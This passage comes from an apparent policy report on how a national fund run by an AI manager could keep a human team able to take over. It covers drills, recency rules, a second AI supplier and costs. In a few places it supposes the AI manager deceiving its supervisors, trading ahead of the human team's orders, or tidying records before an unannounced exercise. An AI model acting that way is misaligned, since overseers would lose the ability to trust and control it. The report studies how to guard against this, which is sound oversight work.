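The contract clause lets one firm take over everything, but neither firm's results have tested whether it could. The board's chief risk officer reviews the main suppliers every quarter, and Borg (2026), in *Quarterly Vendor Risk Assessment*, found no sign that either manager was unable to meet its contract. Her review used available data about the companies and did not test moving the money. State Street probably has the capacity to take on BlackRock's roughly $600 billion, which would have added about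 12 percent to the $5.12 trillion it managed in June 2025.

The board's own staff could not do this work. *Annual Review of the Office of Investments* (McCaffrey, 2025) lists a chief investment officer, a deputy and four analysts. If one manager failed, the plan would again depend on a single firm, and if both failed, it would have no manager. The board accepts this risk. Its spokeswoman, Kim Weaver, ruled out a third manager, saying in *Federal Retirement Thrift* that "two will do the trick."

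The plan's change of record-keeper went much worse. In 2022 it moved members' accounts to a new system run by Accenture Federal Services. GAO, the audit office of the US Congress, reports about 120,000 calls on the first day and average waits that rose from 35 minutes to two hours by the third day. Some problems took months to fix. GAO partly blames the board's incomplete preparation, so the two projects differed in more than their design. But the record-keeping change affected all members at once, whereas in the index fund project the board could stop after moving one fund if something went wrong.

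### A part of the fund that people run

An owner could use the same structure with an AI manager in BlackRock's place and people in State Street's. The people would manage part of the fund, the human-run share, all the time so that they stay able to manage the rest. Sweden relied on the same principle when it closed the pension reserve fund AP1.

Suppose people manage 5 percent of the $2 trillion fund, or $100 billion. If that share held only stock in large American companies, the team would get no practice with currency hedges, wind farms or contested votes. A useful share would be a small copy of the whole fund, with its own bonds, bank agreements and private assets. Its staff would renew about $480 million of currency hedges every business day and negotiate with the owners of buildings next to the ones it holds.

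The owner could pick 350 of the fund's 7,000 companies at random and have a human team decide every vote there, including for shares in the AI manager's portfolio. Otherwise the fund might vote some of its shares for a proposal and others against it. The team would handle about three of the fund's 65 meetings a day in the busy season.

The human team needs to handle a larger share of rare events than of the fund's money. If the fund faced 300 rights issues a year, a team that handled 5 percent of them would see 15, or about two for each of the eight people who handle dividends and corporate actions in the worked example. The owner could instead send the team half of all rights issues, which would give each person one roughly every three weeks. It could do the same with disputed margin calls and bankruptcies, which are too rare for any team to learn from a small share of them.

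If the AI manager were shut down, the team would run its own share as before and apply the rules of reduced mode to the remaining 95 percent. It would already have accounts and contacts at banks, and would have found out which data licences were missing. It would be less prepared for the amount of trading. If the fund trades $4 billion a day, the team usually handles $200 million of that, and an order 20 times larger than usual can move prices in ways its staff have never seen. Trading less in the first weeks would help, as would taking the largest orders to several outside brokers.

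State Street's example is stronger evidence about readiness than about skill. Managing a share of the TSP kept State Street's accounts and index data up to date, but its staff learned their skills by managing trillions of dollars for other clients. A human team that managed only 5 percent of one fund would have less experience to learn from.

The arrangement could also weaken without anyone deciding to end it. The human team could copy the AI manager's holdings, which would protect its results but teach it nothing. Its systems could come to depend on the AI manager's supplier. After two poor years the ministry might cut the team's share of the fund from 5 percent to 2 percent, then restrict it to index funds because they are cheaper. The law could set the share's minimum size and list the assets it must contain, so that a minister would have to change these rules in public. The owner would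 also have to keep the AI manager from seeing the team's orders before they trade, since it could otherwise buy first and make the team look worse than it is.

### Teams with no money to manage

A full shadow team would make every decision the AI manager makes, but only on paper. It would be fully staffed and could take over in hours. However, brokers would not respond to its orders, companies would not challenge its votes, and the team would not learn which of its instructions the custodian would reject. The owner would pay for 192 people whose work changed nothing, and their jobs would be easy to cut when budgets shrank. Some shadow decisions are still worth making where the human-run share can't provide practice, such as in a derivative dispute that comes up once in ten years.

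A core team of 42 is much cheaper. It covers the posts needed in the first hours, but the fund needs more than three times as many posts filled by the third day. The core team can therefore only fill in until other people arrive, and the owner has to know who those people are. The 42 could be the staff who do the same jobs for the human-run share, so the owner wouldn't have to pay two teams.

A register of former staff could supply some of the others. The owner would keep their contact details, agree their pay in advance and renew their security checks. With turnover of 10 percent a year, a fund that began with 100 portfolio managers would have about 65 on the register after ten years. If half of them are available and half of those agree to come, the fund will get about 16, and their experience will mostly be out of date. Some will work for competitors, which creates a conflict of interest.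 After 20 years most of the people on the register will have retired. The register is most useful for finding teachers and people who remember why the fund bought a particular building.

Outside managers are a stronger reserve because they have staff at work every day. But a firm that agrees to stand by for many funds can't rescue them all at once. Suppose it stands by for ten funds, has enough people to rescue two, and each fund has a 5 percent chance of needing rescue in a given year. If the failures were independent, the chance of three or more in one year would be about 1 percent. If an order stopped an AI model that all ten relied on, all ten would need rescue in the same week. The owner should ask who else the firm has promised to help, and which AI systems the firm itself would lose in a shutdown.

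### A second AI from another supplier

A second AI would be the fastest standby. It could read the custodian's records every night, and the owner could give it authority to trade within minutes, well inside the two-hour objective for open orders in the worked example. Unlike human staff, it wouldn't get bored or resign. It would also cost much less than 192 salaries, although the owner would have to pay for testing it and connecting it to brokers and banks.

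The best argument for a second AI may be quality, since it might keep most of the $2 billion a year that the fund in the worked example would give up in reduced mode. If the owner let it run a tenth of the fund, it would be a hot standby like State Street, and people could study cases where the two AIs disagreed.

A standby system might fail together with the AI manager. If each has a probability p of stopping in a given year, and ρ (rho) is the correlation between their failures, the chance that the standby fails in a year when the manager does is p + ρ(1 − p). If p is 2 percent, this chance is 2 percent with no correlation and 31 percent with a correlation of 0.3. No fund would have seen enough failures to estimate ρ, so a fund would have to judge ρ from what the two systems have in common.

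A backup AI system is likely to have a lot in common with the AI manager it replaces. Developers train their models on much of the same public text, often on similar chips in a few companies' data centres. Some also train on the output of other models, which can pass on those models' mistakes. Two systems that learned from the same research may make the same bets, so switching from one to the other could leave the portfolio's largest risk in place. If both made the same error, their agreement would look like confirmation. The overlapping outages of Claude, ChatGPT and Grok in September 2026 showed that a customer can lose several suppliers on one morning, whatever the cause.

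An owner can reduce the risk of losing the AI manager and its backup at the same time by choosing suppliers from different countries, so that no single government can order both to stop. It can also store an open-weight model, whose files anyone can download, and run it on its own computers, since the developer can't withdraw a copy the fund already has. Neither step helps much if the owner has found that AI managers of this kind deceive their supervisors, because a model with similar training would be under the same suspicion.

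A second AI also wouldn't keep experienced people at the fund. After ten years, the fund would have lost as many of them with two AI managers as with one, and it would need someone competent to decide whether to trust the second system. If each system has a 2 percent chance of failing in a given year and the correlation between failures is 0.3, both would fail in the same year about once in 160 years, compared with once in 50 for a single system. A second AI might even speed up the loss of staff, because a finance ministry could reasonably ask why it should keep paying for a human team that it would need so rarely. The answer depends on how bad those remaining cases are, and they include the ones where the owner won't accept any AI.

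A second AI is worth buying in case one supplier has a breakdown, but it shouldn't count as one of the people who can run the fund.

### What AI help a human team may use

Banning the human team from using AI would be hard to defend. Team members would read foreign company reports more slowly than everyone else in the market, and good candidates would go elsewhere. But if AI does most of the team's work, the team becomes another group of supervisors.

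A reasonable test for any tool the standby team uses is whether the team could still meet its deadlines without it. Jobs that must resume within three days should need only ordinary software, such as a spreadsheet, the custodian's website and the brokers' order systems. Research, translation and screening can wait for weeks, so the team could use AI for them if it comes from a company other than the AI manager's supplier and losing it would only slow the work.

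A person also has to make the decision. An analyst who asks a model to summarise a 200-page report is still doing the job if they then decide what the company is worth, but someone who asks for a list of shares to sell and approves it is not, even if the model comes from a different supplier. Tools that rank possible trades fall between these cases, and the owner could require people to write down their own choice before they see the ranking.

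The standby team's independence would be hard to check, because its data provider, broker and email service may each run on the AI manager's underlying model. The owner would have to ask every supplier, and ask again at each contract renewal. It would also have to make the team large enough to work without AI. If AI tools raise productivity by 20 percent, as NBIM's staff estimate theirs do, a team of 164 that relied on them would need about 197 people to do the same work without them.

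### Why able people would take the job

A job that consists mostly of waiting puts off keen investors, who want to invest and know that years without decisions will make it harder to find their next job. Higher pay helps, but it also attracts people who like the idea of being paid to wait. The fund's owner may not find out which kind of person it has hired until a shutdown.

Backup servicers and index managers avoid the problem because their staff already service other lenders' loans or run other clients' funds, so a takeover gives them more of the same work. A national fund can't easily do this, since it has only one portfolio, but letting people run a share of it gives them similar ongoing work. If 60 investors ran $100 billion, each would be responsible for about $1.7 billion on average, which is more than all but a few young portfolio managers anywhere handle. NBIM has roughly $2.9 billion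 for each of its 700 employees, but most of them don't choose investments.

They would also build a record under their own names. Employers ask for returns, even though a few years of returns are a poor measure of skill. Staff could tell interviewers about specific work, such as buying a wind farm or winning a contested vote. If other large funds stop training human managers, this team might become one of the few places where someone can still learn the work. That would help with hiring, but other funds would regularly try to recruit its staff.

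Public comparison with the AI manager could demoralize the team. If the AI earns higher returns in most years, journalists will ask why people manage any of the citizens' money, and the team's best members may wonder too. The ministry could say from the start that people manage a share of the fund so that they stay able to run all of it, and judge the team on whether it meets its deadlines and explains its decisions well. It would still need to remove people who invest badly, because the team would soon stop trying if nobody could be removed for poor work.

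Fixed terms may suit the work better than lifetime careers. Someone could manage part of the human-run share for four years, spend a year at another fund or in the ministry's oversight unit, and then join the register of former staff with recent experience. The private assets need longer terms, because a manager who leaves after four years may never see how a 20-year project turns out. The owner would still have to check that everyone on the rota had done each urgent task recently and could do it under pressure.

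### When nobody else manages the country's companies

A fund that owned 60 percent of every company in its country would have few outsiders able to take over from its AI manager. Domestic investment firms would have shrunk as the fund grew, and many citizens would object to handing control of the country's companies to a foreign firm. A second AI would be easier to find, but it would hold the same power over the economy as the first.

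The human-run share would then mostly involve controlling companies. If the fund had 2,000 companies, the owner could give a team of people full responsibility for 100 of them, chosen from every industry and size. Those companies would have about 800 directors, and the team would fill around 267 seats a year, or about one every business day. It would also decide which new firms to fund in, say, one region, while the AI manager handled the rest.

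Having people manage some of the fund's companies while the AI manages the rest would keep a group who know how to choose directors and refuse money to a weak business. It would also give them real power, and companies would lobby to be under whichever manager they thought more lenient. The owner could reassign companies by lottery every few years, but new people would then have to learn each business.

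## How to keep a standby team in practice and test it

Having people manage a share of the fund gives them regular work, but an employee who only analyses companies might go two years without paying a margin call. Nuclear power and aviation deal with this through recency rules, which require people to have done a task within a set period to stay authorised to do it.

### What reactor operators and pilots must do

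The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) licenses each person who works a reactor's controls. Under *§ 55.53 Conditions of licenses*, in the government's online edition of federal regulations (eCFR), an operator must actively do the job for at least seven 8-hour or five 12-hour shifts every quarter. That is 56 or 60 hours, about a ninth of a full-time job, so a plant can also keep a trainer or manager current.

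An operator who misses the minimum may not return to the controls until they have worked 40 hours under a qualified operator, in the position they will fill. Those hours must include a complete tour of the plant and the procedures for handing over between shifts. At reactors that don't produce power, such as research reactors, operators need only four hours a quarter, and six hours to return if they miss that minimum.

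Operators must also pass a requalification programme, with a practical test every year and a written exam at least every two years. They practise on a simulator of their plant's control room. The plant normally runs these tests, but the NRC can give them itself.

These numbers may change, because the NRC proposed a broad overhaul of reactor regulation in September that would, among other things, make the licensing of control-room staff more flexible (gHale, 2026, *Nuclear Reactor Regulation Overhaul Proposed*).

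eCFR's *§ 61.57 Recent flight experience* requires a pilot carrying passengers to have made three takeoffs and three landings in the past 90 days, in the same category and class of aircraft. Only landings in which the pilot alone handled the controls count. Carrying passengers at night requires three night landings. Flying in cloud requires six instrument approaches within six months, plus practice at holding and at following a course by radio or satellite signals.

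A pilot whose instrument practice has lapsed can catch up by doing the missing tasks. If it lapsed more than six months ago, the pilot needs a proficiency check with an examiner, instructor or other authorised person before flying in cloud again.

For airline pilots, eCFR's *§ 121.439 Pilot qualification* also requires three takeoffs and landings in the previous 90 days in the type of airplane they will fly, though they may use an approved simulator. An airline may not use a pilot who has not met this requirement, and the pilot may not serve.

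Three landings is very little practice, and a pilot can make them after hours on autopilot. The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) warned in a 2013 safety alert that continuous use of automation could erode pilots' ability to recover an aircraft quickly, and encouraged airlines to let crews fly by hand when conditions allow. Since 2019 it has also required airline pilots to practise hand flying in a simulator, including without reliable airspeed readings.

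These minimums count actions and don't measure how well people perform them. The 747 pilots described earlier had more trouble with the reasoning behind manual flight than with the controls. Counting landings is a poor check on that reasoning, so the tests matter too.

### Applying the rules to a fund

A fund's recency rule, like aviation's, should count only tasks that the person did alone. Approving an AI's answer to a margin call or watching a colleague shouldn't count. The rule should also cover each task separately, because someone who trades shares every day may have forgotten how to renew a currency hedge.

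The standby team's examiner needs more independence than American rules require for pilots and nuclear plant operators. Some pilots take their proficiency check with a colleague from their own company, and nuclear plants run most of their own tests. That works partly because regulators oversee both industries. No regulator licenses the staff of a national fund, so the examiner should come from outside the fund, perhaps from the state audit office, with help from retired investors or another country's fund.

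The custodian can enforce the rule through its list of people who may give instructions. When someone fails a test or misses the minimum, the examiner tells the custodian to remove their name. To get back on the list, the person could spend five days working under a colleague who is still on it, including a walk through every account and a full handover. In a real shutdown, people whose authority had lapsed could still help under direction if nobody better were available.

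The fund should also publish how many of the standby team are in practice. If the number fell below the 42 needed for the most urgent posts, the AI manager's right to open new derivative contracts could lapse until the number was back to 42. Anyone who wanted the AI manager to keep its full powers would then have a reason to keep the human team trained.

Harsh penalties can lead people to cheat on the tests, though. In 2014 the US Air Force found that dozens of officers who operated nuclear missiles at a base in Montana had cheated, or known about cheating, on monthly proficiency tests. The pass mark was 90 percent, but commanders used the scores in deciding promotions, so officers felt they needed 100. A fund could reduce this temptation by keeping scores out of decisions on pay and promotion, and by treating a lapse as a routine reason for retraining.

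### A schedule for the year

The table lists the tasks for each standby team member's job. The pass marks are the recovery time objectives from the worked example, minus the time others need before the team can start. For margin payments, that leaves the team three of the eight hours.

| How often | Task | Real money or replay | Pass mark |
|---|---|---|---|
| Monthly | Cancel one broker's open orders by telephone and confirm that none remain | Real | 1 hour |
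| Monthly | Replace expiring currency hedges with a bank the person has not used recently | Real | Same day |
| Quarterly | Check and pay two margin calls from the banks' own statements | Real | 3 hours each |
| Quarterly | Settle a day's trades with the usual system switched off | Real | 1 day |
| Quarterly | Respond to a rights issue, from the notice to the custodian's confirmation | Real | 3 days |
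| Quarterly | Handle open orders, margin and hedges at full size on the worst day of a past crisis | Replay | 1 hour, 3 hours and 1 day |
| Yearly | Pay the treasury a small sum from the reserve account | Real | 1 day |
| Yearly | Decide a contested vote and defend the decision to the examiner | Real | 1 week |
| Yearly | Rebuild and value the fund's holdings from the custodian's records | Real records | 2 weeks |
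| Yearly | Take over the whole fund | Real or replay | Every deadline above |

The number of real events limits how often each person can practise. Covering the eight margin posts in three shifts takes 24 people. If the human-run share has one margin call every business day, there are about 63 in a quarter, or two or three for each person, so the team could not meet a monthly requirement. Replays have to supply the rest of the practice, including anything too rare or dangerous to practise with real money.

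The schedule is weakest for private assets. Staff can rehearse a call for money from a partner in a wind farm, but buying or selling a wind farm might take a year, so the people who handle these assets need to work on real deals.

### Replaying a market at full size

In a replay, the fund feeds the team recorded market data as if it were live. A natural choice would be the last week of September 2022, when British pension funds faced margin calls. The team would soon recognise it, so the examiner should change the dates and names and add events from other crises.

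Recorded prices have another flaw, which is that they don't react to the team's orders. A trainee could sell $4 billion of shares in a replay without moving the price. The simulator therefore has to estimate the effect, and a common rule of thumb is

price move ≈ σ × √(Q ÷ V)

where σ is the share's typical daily price change, Q is the size of the order and V is the value of that share traded in a day. Suppose the typical daily change is 2 percent. An order worth 1 percent of the day's trading would move the price by about 0.2 percent. If the team had to place an order 20 times larger, as it might in a takeover, the move would be about 0.9 percent. The loss per dollar is 4.5 times as large and there are 20 times as many dollars, so the order costs about 90 times as much.

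The formula describes ordinary conditions, and the true cost could be much higher in a crash. The simulator should therefore also include people who play the outside parties the fund deals with. One might play a banker who disputes the margin calculation or refuses to renew a hedge, and another a custodian's clerk who rejects an instruction because the signature is out of date.

Some of the work can be practised only through role-play. If the fund owned 60 percent of the country's companies, the team would have to practise removing a chief executive or refusing money to a failing firm, and no recorded data would show how the board would have reacted. Former directors could play the board, though they would have much less to lose than real directors.

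### A full takeover exercise

The yearly exercise tests whether the separate skills work together. The examiner picks a date and tells only a few people, such as the minister and a senior person at the custodian. They must arrange the exercise on paper or on separate systems so that the AI manager doesn't learn of it. They also agree when they would stop it, for example if shares fall by 5 percent in a day or a payment to citizens is at risk.

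Suppose the minister signs the order at 3 p.m. on a Tuesday. The custodian, brokers and banks stop accepting instructions from the AI manager and start taking them from people on the current staff list. The duty officer calls the first team on telephones that don't depend on the AI manager's supplier, and the examiner records who answers.

By 5 p.m. the team should have dealt with every open order. The examiner has arranged for one broker to leave an order off its list, to see whether anyone checks the list against the previous day's trades. By 11 p.m. the team should have paid all the margin due, including one call that the examiner has deliberately made wrong.

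On Wednesday the team settles trades, renews hedges and prepares the next payment to the treasury. By Friday, 47 posts should be filled, and the examiner checks whether the newcomers can log in. The following Tuesday, the team briefs the ministry on what the fund owns and owes, and on the three risks that worry the team most. The examiner compares the briefing with the custodian's records.

In the last step, the team hands the fund back to the AI manager and tells it what they have changed and promised, much as one shift of reactor operators briefs the next. This also tests whether the AI manager can cope with a portfolio that people have changed.

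The owner would probably learn on the first afternoon of the exercise that the standby team needs permanent authority to cancel orders, even before the ministry appoints it to run the fund. In the worked example, the ministry has four hours to appoint a team, but someone has to control open orders within two.

The examiner should report within a month of the test. The report should list how long each function took, since paying margin with only ten minutes to spare is a warning even if the team passes. For each failure, it should give the cause, the person who must fix it and a date for a new test, perhaps within 90 days. The ministry can publish everything except details that would help an attacker or a trader.

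The first exercise should use a replay, and the next could stop only the AI systems that support the human-run share. Eventually the owner should stop the AI manager itself for a few days, because nothing else tests whether the brokers and banks obey the new list. Under the worked example's assumptions, this would cost about $8 million a day in lost returns, plus the cost of any mistakes. A reasonable objection is that a test that causes a default would do more harm than it prevents. Running the first live test in reduced mode, with extra cash set aside for margin, makes a default much less likely.

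### How an exercise can mislead

A team that has advance notice of a test can cancel holidays, renew passwords and reread the manual. Even in an unannounced exercise, staff have an advantage if they know what kind of failure to expect. In a 2013 simulator study, Casner, Geven and Williams found that airline pilots handled emergencies well when they were presented as in training, but had more trouble when the same emergencies came as a surprise.

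If the team works from the AI manager's list of positions and its explanations, the exercise covers only a planned replacement or a loss of service. At least every other year, the owner should run the exercise as if it no longer trusted the AI manager, with the AI manager's files locked away. Another reason to hide the date from the AI manager is that it could tidy its records or close awkward positions beforehand.

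A standby team that has only worked in calm markets might never have had to sell bonds at short notice to pay margin. In the worked example, a 5 percent market move would mean $5 billion of margin on the fund's derivatives. The owner can't schedule a crash, so it should combine a live exercise with one that replays a past crash.

**Testing only the best staff.** Managers will want to put their strongest people on duty for the exercise. Suppose six of the 24 people who handle margin can't do it properly, and eight of the 24 take part. Managers choosing the eight could leave out all six, while a random draw by the examiner would have about a 6 percent chance of doing so.

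A good record in yearly exercises is also weaker evidence than it seems. A team with a one-in-four chance of failing each exercise would pass five in a row 24 percent of the time. The monthly and quarterly tests matter because they produce hundreds of results a year.

### Two companies that lost their computers

Norsk Hydro, a Norwegian aluminium company with about 35,000 employees, lost much of its computer network on 19 March 2019 to ransomware, software that encrypts a victim's files so that criminals can demand payment for the key. Hydro refused to pay. It isolated its plants from each other, restored its systems from backups and ran what it could by hand, with printed orders. Some retired workers came back to help because they remembered how the plants used to work.

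Hydro's smelters kept producing with more manual work than usual. In the division that presses aluminium into shapes, most units were back to 70 or 80 percent of normal output after a week, but the unit that makes parts for buildings was almost at a standstill. Hydro estimated the cost at 300 to 350 million kroner for the first week and 550 to 650 million for the first half of the year, roughly 0.4 percent of its annual revenue. It also published its first-quarter accounts five weeks late, a delay longer than the four weeks the worked example allows a fund to go without a valuation.

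Ukraine's grid operators recovered faster. On 23 December 2015, hackers took remote control of computers at three regional electricity companies and opened circuit breakers at roughly 30 substations, cutting power to about 225,000 customers. They also wiped computers, disabled the equipment control rooms used to operate the substations, and flooded a call centre with fake calls so customers couldn't report faults.

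The companies sent crews to the substations to close the breakers by hand, and power returned within about one to six hours. The lost electricity was small, about 73 megawatt-hours. But the control rooms still weren't fully working two months later, so the companies had to keep operating parts of the network by hand. There seems to be no public figure for the extra labour this took.

Both cases support keeping people who can do the work without computers, but a fund would be in a harder position after ten years of AI management. The Ukrainian crews already knew the substations, and Hydro's staff had been making aluminium the day before. Physical work is also easier to check, since people can see whether a breaker is open or closed. Hydro's late accounts are closer to the fund's problem, because the company had the skilled people but not the records.

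The hackers in the Ukrainian attack targeted the means of recovery as well as the grid, which suggests that the examiner in a takeover exercise should sometimes take away the team's telephones or its access to the building. The exercise could also last longer than a week, because a team that can run the fund for three days on adrenaline may not be able to do so for two months.

### AI tools that leave some of the work to people

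Between exercises, the standby team will probably use AI for some of its research, and the design of those tools may affect how much skill the team keeps. In the Turkish school experiment described earlier, a chatbot that gave hints largely avoided the harm done by one that gave answers. But *Designing Against Deskilling* (Maier, Schwabe and colleagues, 2026) cites research in which withholding answers discouraged weaker learners, and in which users got around the limits when they had an unrestricted tool. A fund analyst under time pressure would have a reason and the means to do the same.

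The researchers therefore tested whether people would choose to do more of the work themselves. In August 2026 they asked 704 adults in the UK to practise ten fraction problems and then take a six-question test without help. One group practised without AI. The others had an assistant that gave guidance by default and a full answer only on request.

Some of those with the assistant received feedback after each problem. It described how they had used the assistant, explained what this meant for their own practice and suggested something to notice about their understanding. Others earned ten points for solving a problem alone or with general guidance, five if they asked for an intermediate result and one if they asked for the full answer. Another group got both feedback and points.

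| Group | Problems where people asked for the full answer | Score on the test without AI |
|---|---|---|
| No AI | – | 65% |
| AI only | 18% | 62% |
| AI with feedback | 13% | 67% |
| AI with points | 15% | 58% |
| AI with both | 10% | 64% |

Feedback roughly halved the odds that someone would ask for a full answer, and raised the odds of a correct answer on the test by about 50 percent. It seems to have worked mainly by breaking the habit of asking for one full answer after another. People without feedback who had asked for a full answer asked for another on the next problem 70 percent of the time, compared with 56 percent for people with feedback. The points had no significant effect on requests for full answers or on test scores. People who could earn points used the assistant less overall, including for help that might have taught them something.

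The evidence for feedback is fairly weak. Maier and colleagues used one-sided tests, which look for an effect only in the predicted direction. Two-sided tests would have put both results just short of the usual standard for significance. The group with feedback also did about as well as the group with no AI, so the feedback may have prevented a loss of skill but didn't clearly add any. The points were worth no money, so their failure is only weak evidence about whether bonuses would work.

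The test also came minutes after the practice. Nobody has shown that such feedback keeps an experienced professional able to work alone after several years, which a fund would need. Coding research gives some reason for caution about how much people learn from AI help. Maier and colleagues cite a meta-analysis in which AI help raised productivity but had no significant effect on learning.

Still, a fund could copy the design cheaply. Its tools could give guidance first, provide a full answer only on deliberate request, and show each analyst every month how often they had asked for one. The fund could also use the log of these requests for its recency rule, counting a margin calculation only if the person had done it without asking for the answer. The log would have to be kept on the fund's own computers, and the examiner would still need to test people with the tools switched off, since an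 analyst could ask a chatbot on a private phone.

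## What standing capacity costs and what it is worth

Regular practice, yearly exercises and a human-run share of the fund all cost money, and in most years the fund won't need them because the AI manager will keep working. To decide how much to spend, an owner can compare the yearly cost with the losses that a faster human takeover would prevent. The owner can estimate staff costs roughly from existing funds, but has to rely on assumptions for the losses, because no national fund appears to have an AI manager yet.

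### Staff and costs at four large funds

Japan's Government Pension Investment Fund (GPIF), which invests the country's pension reserves, is about as large as the fund in the worked example but has a small staff. GPIF's *令和７事業年度 事業報告書*, its business report for the year to March 2026, lists 210 full-time employees and ¥293.6 trillion (roughly $2 trillion) of assets. GPIF spent ¥69.5 billion that year, about 2.4 basis points of its assets, including ¥3.1 billion on its own staff.

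GPIF can do this because it pays outside firms to do most of its investing. Their fees came to ¥57.1 billion, according to GPIF's annual review, *2025年度 業務概況書* (2026). The Japan Times traces the small staff to the years after GPIF's founding in 2006, when it outsourced most of its investments and held mainly Japanese bonds. GPIF had 229 officers and staff in April 2026, 30 more than a year earlier. Like Nevada's two investment officers, GPIF's staff oversee a fund that other firms largely run, so 210 is a lower bound for a team that has to run one itself.

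Norway does more of the work in-house. Norges Bank Investment Management's *Key figures* reports 678 employees at the end of 2025 and costs of 7.5 billion kroner, or 3.8 basis points of assets. Fees to outside managers made up 39 percent of those costs. CEM Benchmarking, a firm that compares pension funds' costs, finds that Norway's fund has been 11 to 19 basis points cheaper than its peers since 2012, after adjusting for size and asset mix.

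The Thrift Savings Plan, which has two outside index managers, spent $432 million in 2025, when its assets averaged $1,006 billion, according to the Federal Retirement Thrift Investment Board's *TSP Annual Review* (2026). That is 4.3 basis points, or 3.4 after forfeited contributions and other income covered part of the cost. Much of the spending is for members' accounts, which a national fund doesn't have.

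Canada's CPP fund costs much more to run because its staff buy and manage many companies, buildings and infrastructure projects. Wealth Professional puts the fund's operating expenses at C$1.757 billion in the year to March 2026, or 23.1 basis points, before fees to outside managers. PSP Investments reported 24.7 basis points.

| Fund | Assets | Staff | Yearly cost in basis points | What the cost covers |
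|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPIF | ¥293.6 trillion | 210 | 2.4 | Mostly fees to outside managers |
| Thrift Savings Plan | $1,006 billion | 267 authorised | 4.3 | Outside index managers and members' accounts |
| Norway | 21,268 billion kroner | 678 | 3.8 | Own staff, outside managers and custodian |
| CPP | C$793.3 billion | About 2,200 | 23.1 | Own operations, without outside managers' fees |

The CPP fund had assets of US$574.2 billion, according to Chief Investment Officer's *CPP Investments’ 7.8% Fiscal 2026 Return Buoyed by IT, Communications Sectors*. A $2 trillion fund with the same staffing and spending per dollar would employ about 7,600 people and spend $4.6 billion a year. That is surely too high, since a fund that doubles in size doesn't need twice the staff. At Norway's 3.8 basis points, the cost would be $760 million a year, which is the best guide to what a full human team would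 cost for a fund that stays close to its index.

Pay at Norway's fund also helps in estimating the cost of a standby team. In 2025 the fund paid 362 million kroner in performance pay to 229 employees who work directly on investment decisions. Staff entitled to performance pay earned 541 million kroner in fixed salaries. If these were the same people, their combined pay averaged about 3.9 million kroner, or $390,000, each. The average for all staff was closer to $210,000.

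### The yearly cost and the yearly benefit

The cost of standing capacity has four parts:

yearly cost = staff + systems + drills + h × A × g

Here A is the value of the fund, h is the fraction that people manage, and g is the extra yearly return the AI manager would have earned on that fraction.

The benefit depends on how often the AI manager stops and how much a faster takeover saves:

yearly benefit = p × d × A × (T₀ − T₁) ÷ 12

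In this formula p is the chance of a shutdown in a given year, and d is the cost of a full year's disruption as a fraction of the fund. T₀ is the number of months a takeover lasts without standing capacity, and T₁ is the number with it.

Every input in the next table is an assumption.

| Input | Assumed value |
|---|---|
| Fund | $2 trillion |
| Staff | 150 people at $400,000 each, or $60 million a year |
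| Separate software, computers and data licences | $50 million a year |
| Drills | $40 million a year |
| AI manager's advantage over people | 0.5 percentage points a year |
| Cost of disruption | 1% of the fund a year |
| Length of takeover | 12 months without a standby team, 1 month with one |

The figure of 150 people is a round number slightly below the 164 posts in the earlier table. A full shadow team of 192 would cost $77 million. The 0.5-point advantage is for a better AI manager than the one in earlier sections, which beat the index by 0.1 points. That advantage would be worth $10 billion a year, or $40 million per trading day, so stopping the AI manager for a five-day exercise could cost $200 million. The table spreads the cost of one such exercise over five years. The true cost should be lower, since the fund would keep the AI manager's holdings during the exercise.

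A year of disruption would cost $20 billion and a month about $1.7 billion, so a team that shortens the disruption from a year to a month saves $18.3 billion per shutdown. The team's salaries cost $60 million a year, or 0.3 basis points, and are worth paying if the yearly chance of a shutdown is at least 0.33 percent (60 million ÷ 18.3 billion), or one shutdown in about 300 years. Systems and drills raise the yearly cost to $150 million, or 0.75 basis points, and the break-even chance to 0.82 percent, or one shutdown in about 120 years.

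The 1 percent for disruption is the weakest number here. It covers mistimed sales, lapsed claims, unpaid margin and unfilled board seats, beyond the lost advantage of the AI manager, and nobody has measured it. Norway's fund recorded 178 unwanted incidents in 2025, with an estimated effect of 142 million kroner, or about 0.0007 percent of the fund. Five of the nine significant incidents were failures of IT systems or their availability. The 1 percent assumption is some 1,500 times larger than the recorded effect, but the fund had nearly 700 people to notice and fix such failures.

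The formula also unrealistically spreads the harm evenly over the months. Most of the danger lies in the first days, when margin and open orders need immediate attention, while a fund that has settled into reduced mode may lose very little each month. A team that got the fund safely through the first two weeks might therefore provide much more than a proportional share of the benefit.

### The price of giving people money to manage

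If people ran 10 percent of the fund and earned 0.5 percentage points a year less than the AI manager, the fund would give up $1 billion a year, which is 5 basis points of its assets and almost 17 times the salaries. The total yearly cost of the capacity would rise to $1.15 billion, and the yearly chance of a shutdown at which it breaks even would rise to 6.3 percent, or about one shutdown every 16 years.

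Running the money costs little by comparison, provided the fund's own staff do it. Norges Bank Investment Management spends 1.8 basis points on money that tracks the index, 3.5 on money its staff invest by picking shares, and 29.4 on money it gives to outside managers. On $200 billion, these rates come to $36 million, $70 million and $588 million. The assumed team costs 3 basis points of the money it would manage, in line with Norway's in-house figures, though Norway spreads its costs over a much larger portfolio.

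The $1 billion figure is probably too high if the AI manager's best ideas can absorb only a limited amount of money. Suppose it makes an extra $10 billion a year by buying neglected shares until their prices rise. With $1.8 trillion it could still buy most of the same shares and lose little of that profit.

People might also lag the AI by less than 0.5 points, or not at all. Norway's fund beat its benchmark by 0.24 points a year before costs between 1998 and 2025. If the AI manager beat the index by only 0.1 points, a human team with Norway's record would earn the fund more than the AI did. An owner can't count on this, because the people who set that record managed the whole portfolio with large teams.

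The gap could be far wider in a single year. If the team trailed by 5.4 percentage points, as the CPP fund trailed its benchmark in the year to March 2026, the $200 billion would earn $10.8 billion less, almost eleven times the expected cost, though the team could be ahead by as much the next year.

Since the share is so expensive, the owner should ask what it adds to an existing standby team. If a team that had never managed real money would need six months instead of one to take over, the share would save five months of disruption, or $8.3 billion per shutdown.

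| Human-run share | Return given up each year | Break-even chance of a shutdown |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | $1 billion | 12% |
| 5% | $500 million | 6% |
| 2% | $200 million | 2.4% |
| 1% | $100 million | 1.2% |

On these numbers, a 10 percent share is hard to justify by faster takeovers alone, while 1 or 2 percent is fairly easy to justify. One percent is still $20 billion, and the staff managing it would renew hedges, pay margin and vote shares every week.

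But a share that small has drawbacks. If the team had to take over, its orders could be 100 times their usual size. Its share of the private assets would also be at most $1.8 billion, perhaps a few office buildings and a stake in a wind farm, so it would need extra private deals to stay in practice.

### How much harm the owner will tolerate

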